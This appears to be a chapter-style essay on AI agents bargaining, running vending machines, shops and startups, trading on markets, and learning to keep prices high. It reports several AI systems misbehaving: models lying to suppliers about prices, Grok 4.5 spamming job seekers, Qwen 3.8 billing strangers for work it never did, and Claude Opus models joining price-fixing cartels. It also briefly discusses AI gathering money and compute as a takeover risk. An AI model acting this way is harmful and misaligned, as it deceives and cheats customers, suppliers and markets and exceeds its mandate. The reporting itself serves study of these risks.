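Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) provides some evidence about bargaining when both sides use AI. In the experiment, 69 of the company's employees let Claude agents buy and sell their belongings. Each employee had a budget of $100, and the agents made deals without human approval. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees then exchanged the goods. Anthropic also ran hypothetical versions of the market in which some employees unknowingly had a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, instead of Claude Opus 4.5.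 For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more than Haiku as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. The median price was $12. In one case, Opus sold a broken folding bike for $65, while Haiku sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38.

The employees with the weaker model didn't seem to notice their disadvantage. They rated Haiku's deals 4.06 on average and Opus's 4.05, on a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides. A company or government with a slightly worse AI negotiator might likewise keep accepting poor terms without realising it.

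However, a more capable model doesn't always get its user a better deal. In simulated bargaining between buyers and suppliers, *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) found that more capable models tended to reach balanced deals. When the researchers tripled the profit margin, the smaller models' deals moved in the buyer's favour, while the buyer's share under the most advanced model stayed fairly stable. Telling a model to be tougher may not help either. In Project Deal, instructions to bargain aggressively had no significant effect on what buyers paid, or on what sellers received after Anthropic adjusted for their higher asking prices.

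## AI in business and financial markets

Running a business combines skills that most other experiments test one at a time. A shopkeeper has to forecast demand, bargain with suppliers, win customers and respond to competitors, and the bank balance shows how well the business is doing. Researchers first gave LLMs simulated companies to run, then real ones.

### A battery company in the classroom

*How Well Can AI Do Strategy?* (Allen and McDonald, 2026) tested 34 LLMs on Back Bay Battery, a computer simulation that business schools use to teach strategy. The player manages a battery maker for eight years. An established type of battery brings in about 80% of revenue at first, but foreign competition cuts into its sales around the fourth year. A newer type brings in the rest and could grow explosively, but only after several years of research spending that yields little. Each year the player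 sets prices, forecasts sales and divides a research budget that is too small to fund everything. A player who misses a sales forecast too badly or loses money three years in a row is fired.

Four of six models could describe the simulation and how to win it when asked about it by name. Allen and McDonald therefore renamed the company, its products and its customers, after which none of the six could give useful advice from memory. They compared the models with the first attempts of 249 MBA students at a leading American university. The overall score gave equal weight to total profit, total revenue and the new battery's revenue in the final year, each scaled from 0 for the worst run to 1 for the best.

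The models of 2022 and 2023 did much worse than the students. Several lighter models released by early 2025 beat the students' average, with OpenAI's o3-mini in first place. But the newer GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and later Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3, all scored below the students' average, although they did better than their predecessors on science questions and most other tests. They tended to earn high profits from the old battery and neglect the new one. GPT-5 recommended pausing all research on the new battery because of "long lead times".

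The choice of score partly explains this. Neither the models nor the students knew whether to maximise profit, revenue or growth. Suppose one player scores 0.9 for profit, 0.4 for revenue and 0.1 for the new battery, while another scores 0.6, 0.6 and 0.5. With equal weights, the second player wins by 0.57 to 0.47. If profit counts for 70% and the other two for 15% each, the first wins by about 0.71 to 0.59.

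But misreading the goal was only part of the newest models' trouble. When Allen and McDonald told the models to focus on the new technology, GPT-5 improved only slightly and still did worse than the lighter models had done without that advice. The same instruction made o3-mini do much worse, because it overspent on the new battery and was fired early. These models could pursue either goal but struggled to balance the two. The students had an advantage because their course covered this dilemma. The simulation also has no real competitors, only price pressure and news that its designers wrote in advance.

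### A year with a vending machine

Andon Labs, a company that tests the safety of AI systems, has LLMs run a simulated vending machine for months at a time. *Vending-Bench* (Petersson, 2025), the first version of the test, found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini made a profit in most runs, but that every model had runs that went badly wrong. A model would misread a delivery schedule or forget an order, and some then fell into "meltdown" loops from which they rarely recovered. The breakdowns had no clear connection with when the model's working memory filled up.

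Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* is a harder test that gives a model $500 and a simulated year to find suppliers, negotiate by email, stock a vending machine and set prices. Some suppliers try to cheat it or go out of business, and customers demand refunds. GPT-6 Astra leads with an average final balance of $15,515, and the best score has risen by about $822 a month. The leading models now work steadily through the whole year, and much of their success comes from finding good prices from suppliers.

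Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* page cites an estimate by Andon Labs that a strong human strategy could make roughly $63,000, about four times Astra's balance. If AI balances kept rising by $822 a month, they would take almost five more years to reach that figure. But Andon Labs based the estimate on a calculation of what the vending machine could earn, so it doesn't show how well people would do in practice.

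Andon Labs also runs an "arena" in which several models operate machines at the same location. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) gives results for three models, both alone and in competition with one another:

| Model | Final balance alone | Final balance in the arena | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | $10,530 | −27% |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | $7,930 | −25% |
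| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | $8,094 | −12% |

The best model kept its lead, but all three ended with less money when they had competent rivals.

All three also lied to suppliers. Opus 5.5 told a new supplier that it paid $1.00 for a can of soda when it was paying $1.35, and the supplier matched the false price. Astra earned the most without lying. Lying may also work less well in reality, where suppliers can talk to one another and stop dealing with a customer they don't trust.

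### Shops with real customers

In 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small automated shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month (Anthropic, *Project Vend*). Andon Labs later installed machines at several companies. According to its *Safety Report August 2025*, the agents running them decided what to stock, what to charge and which suppliers to use. Customers could send the agents requests, and Andon Labs' staff charged a fee for physical work such as restocking.

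The first shop run by Claude lost money. The Decoder reports that employees talked Claude into selling them tungsten cubes for a tiny fraction of their value. In a second phase, with the newer Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5 and additional machines in New York and London, the business became profitable and rarely had a losing week. Anthropic had also given the agent better tools, such as software for keeping track of customers, so the better models may explain only part of the improvement. Anthropic still saw a wide gap between a capable agent and a completely robust one.

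PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026) reports that Wall Street Journal journalists persuaded an AI agent running a vending machine in their newsroom to give away all its stock, including a PlayStation 5 and a live fish. As with the Go program KataGo, people found a weakness by trying things that an ordinary opponent wouldn't. One such mistake can cancel out a lot of competent work. A shop that makes $2 on a typical sale needs 250 sales to pay for one $500 console.

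Andon Labs has since given agents larger businesses. One called Mona received a lease, a budget and full authority over a café in Stockholm. Trade was brisk in the first two weeks, judging by the headline of PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026). But an AI-run café attracts curious visitors, and high sales don't guarantee a profit. At the company's AI-run store in San Francisco, a reporter found no customers and nothing useful to buy, and the store was losing money fast, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

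### Fifteen new companies and no profits

In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five real companies on 30 November 2026. The models had $1,000 per company and 77 hours to make a profit, and they had to come up with something to sell and find people to buy it.

*AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) describes companies that each had a bank account, a way to take card payments, a website and the ability to create helper agents. They couldn't contact strangers uninvited, had to deliver within 24 hours, and had to offer something that customers couldn't get just by asking a chatbot.

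| Model | Sales | Revenue | Average result per company |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $0 | −$89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $698 | −$203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $128 | −$256 |

All 15 AI-run companies lost money, $2,742 in total, before counting the cost of running the models. Leaving the $1,000 in the bank would have produced a better result than any of them did. Astra won because it came closest to doing that, spending little on advertising and reading the delivery rule so literally that it turned away paying customers. Astra concluded that doing nothing was most profitable, which Andon Labs attributed more to pessimism than to data, according to 新智元's *AI开15家真公司77小时12单无一盈利* (2026).

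Claude was the only model that sold regularly, but it overspent on advertising. One of its companies, which sold same-day funeral programmes, took in $338 from two sales but lost $503, the largest loss of all. About 1.7% of the people who clicked on Claude's advertisements bought something, compared with roughly 4% for a typical business run by people. At 4% with the same advertisements, Claude's revenue would have been about $1,640, and its five companies together would have lost about $70 instead of $1,013, assuming the extra orders cost nothing to fill.

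Claude therefore wasn't very far from breaking even, and few human founders would make a profit in their first three days. The results show that the leading models of late 2026 can't yet quickly and reliably turn a small amount of money into a larger one by starting businesses. They can't be used to judge whether AI is a worse founder than a person, because no people took part under the same rules.

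AI models given fewer rules behaved worse and earned no more. Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes an experiment in which seven models each got $300, a computer and an instruction to make as much money as possible. After 72 hours they had no revenue and had cost nearly $3,200, mostly in fees for running the models. Grok 4.5 collected the addresses of about 780 job seekers and sent them spam. Qwen 3.8 sent so many emails that its providers blocked it. It then billed strangers for over $12,000 of work it hadn't done, and Bottleneck Labs cancelled the invoices. An AI trying to gather resources through business depends on email providers, banks and payment companies, any of which can shut it out.

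### Trading and luck

Financial markets should suit AI better than shopkeeping does. Traders don't have to invent a product or find customers, and they get quick feedback and plenty of data.

The best-known early contest between LLMs was Alpha Arena, run by the company Nof1 in October and November 2025. Six models each received $10,000 to trade cryptocurrency contracts for about two and a half weeks. Alibaba's Qwen3 Max gained about 22% and a DeepSeek model about 5%, while Claude, Grok, Gemini and GPT-5 lost between 31% and 63%. On average, the six models lost about 28%.

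Qwen's win is weak evidence of skill. The six results had a standard deviation of about 35 percentage points. With that much variation, the best of six equally skilled traders would typically finish about 1.27 standard deviations, or 44 points, above the average by luck. Qwen finished 50 points above the average. A contest would have to last much longer, or include many more independent bets, to separate skill from luck.

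Developers of specialised forecasting systems report much better results. In July 2026 Alexander wrote that the company FutureSearch claimed to be beating the stock market by 25% with a market-neutral portfolio, which bets on some shares doing better than others and so doesn't depend on the market rising. He noted that this could be luck. If luck alone typically moves such a portfolio by 15% a year, about one unskilled investor in 20 would be at least 25% ahead after a year, and the other 19 would be less likely to present their results at a conference.

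The founder of another company, Preseen, told Alexander that its AI had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, an exchange where people bet on real events. This is harder to attribute to luck. Someone who makes only fair bets has at most about a 1 in 57,000 chance of doing that, whatever betting system they use. A popular exchange may have enough customers for it to happen to somebody. But Preseen's bots have also done well in contests that other people score, taking third place in the spring Metaculus Cup and first place in a Metaculus tournament on finance, where one bot beat every human. Skill is therefore the more likely explanation, though the $2 million figure is the founder's own.

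### Why the profits ran out

If Preseen's AI multiplied its money by the same factor again, it would have over $100 billion. Alexander asked the founder whether the AI could repeat its first result in another seven months. The founder said no, because Kalshi has a limited amount of easy money and the AI had already taken it. Other people with similar AIs were also starting to compete for what was left.

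A simple example shows why a bigger budget wouldn't help. Suppose an AI finds 60-cent tickets that each pay a dollar if a government survives, and the true chance of survival is 70%. Each purchase uses up the cheapest offers, so suppose the price rises by one cent for every 1,000 tickets the AI buys. After 10,000 tickets, the price is 70 cents and the AI has no reason to buy more. It has paid about 65 cents per ticket, or $6,500 in total, for tickets that together pay $7,000 on average. Its expected profit is $500, and would be the same if it had $65 million to spend.

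A bettor in a betting market profits from other people's mistakes about the price, but the bettor's own purchases correct those mistakes. Alexander explains that a successful bettor can often put only a few thousand dollars into a market before the price corrects. A person may need several hours to find such a market and work out what to bet. An AI can bet on hundreds of markets a week, so much of its advantage comes from the number of markets it can cover.

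Competitors divide the same $500. If ten people have equally good AIs, each can expect about $50. With a hundred, each can expect about $5, less than the $8 that FutureSearch charged for a single forecast, so accuracy alone is no longer profitable, even though each AI is as accurate as the first one was. The fastest may still make money by buying the cheap tickets before the others, and so may anyone who knows something the rest don't.

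The stock market could absorb bets of billions of dollars, but its traders already include firms with excellent data and their own AI, so pricing mistakes worth that much are harder to find than in smaller markets. An AI is therefore unlikely to take over the economy by trading alone. But much smaller profits could be dangerous. An AI that began with almost nothing and made $2 million could rent a lot of computing power or hire people to do what it can't.

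### Hayek's argument about dispersed knowledge

An AI might be a good trader and still know far too little to manage an economy. Friedrich Hayek argued in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) that no central planner could know enough, because the knowledge is scattered among millions of people. One person knows that a ship is leaving half empty, and another knows that a machine tends to overheat. Nobody could collect all these facts before they went out of date, but prices let people benefit from them anyway. If a tin mine closes, tin becomes more expensive and factories use less of it, even if their managers never hear about the mine.

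Hayek later added that competition produces knowledge that didn't exist before. Claude's funeral company is a small example. Before it opened, nobody knew how many people would pay an average of $169 for a same-day programme, and Claude couldn't have found out by reading about funerals. It had to make the offer and pay for advertisements, and two people bought programmes.

One reply is that AI can gather far more information than any planner could in Hayek's time. *AI as strategist* (2026), an article by the economist Joshua Gans, presents a theoretical model of company strategy in which AI's main advantage is that it can investigate at low cost. Gans expects AI to be best at decisions where data is plentiful and managers can see that its advice works, such as how much stock each shop should hold. People would keep an advantage in judging whether a brand will appeal to customers in a new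 country, because that depends on experience nobody has written down.

Gans adds that a correct decision is worth little if employees don't trust it enough to carry it out. A company can get around this by giving the AI formal authority, though that authority matters less as the AI builds a good record. An AI might also make more credible threats than a person. If it announces that it will build a huge factory, competitors may believe it because they think a program is less likely to abandon a plan. Gans doesn't test these theoretical claims.

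Hayek's argument is also aimed at someone who wants to replace the market, and dispersed knowledge is a serious obstacle to an AI that tries to plan an entire economy. A company only has to know more than its competitors, and it can use market prices just as they do. Dispersed knowledge is therefore a much smaller obstacle to an AI that tries to make money in the market, such as the AI chief executive that Barak and Edelman imagined.

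### Programs that learn to keep prices high

A company can also profit from AI without outsmarting any competitor. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues let simple learning programs set prices for competing sellers in a simulated market. The programs couldn't communicate, and nobody told them to cooperate.

Each program kept a table with an estimate, Q(s,p), of the long-run profit from charging price p when the sellers' last prices were s. After every round it updated the entry it had just used:

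new Q(s,p) = (1 − α) × old Q(s,p) + α × (π + δ × best Q(s′))

Here π is the profit from that round, and best Q(s′) is the highest estimate in the table for the new situation s′. The number δ sets how much future profit counts, and α sets how quickly new experience replaces old. At first the programs tried many prices at random, then increasingly chose the price with the highest estimate.

The researchers measured profits on a scale from 0%, the competitive level, to 100%, the monopoly level. If each seller would earn $100 a day under competition and $150 under a monopoly, 80% means $140. Two programs typically reached 70% to 90%. The figure fell to 64% with three programs and 56% with four.

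The programs had also learned to punish price cuts. When the researchers forced one to lower its price for a single round, the other lowered its own, and both then gradually returned to the high price. The same kind of punishment makes cooperation worthwhile in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, but these programs had no representation of an agreement and stored only the previous round.

Pricing algorithms that learn from scratch took hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn to keep prices above the competitive level. A shop that changed its price every hour would need 57 years to complete 500,000 rounds. LLMs are much faster because their training already covers a lot about pricing. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) found that agents based on GPT-4 reached prices above the competitive level within a few hundred rounds. Small changes in the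 wording of their instructions greatly affected how high prices went.

*Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) found signs of the same effect in a real market, German petrol stations. Where two or three stations competed, profit margins rose only if all of them appeared to have adopted pricing software. The researchers had to infer adoption from price patterns. Better knowledge of customers does not easily explain the result, because it should have raised a station's margins even when its neighbours had no software.

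LLMs that can communicate with each other sometimes form cartels openly. Futurism reported that Claude Opus 4.6 did so in the vending machine arena. In a later game, GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). Andon Labs found that Claude Opus 5 proposed or joined cartels in all six of its arena games, whereas its successor, Opus 5.5, considered collusion about thirty times and always rejected it. Developers may therefore be able to train open price-fixing out of a model. Silent collusion is harder to prevent, because a program can arrive at high prices just by learning which prices earn the most.

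Competition law has the same difficulty, since it mainly prohibits agreements between companies and these programs never make any. Customers could have their own AI compare prices at every shop in the country, but this would help only if at least one shop charged less.
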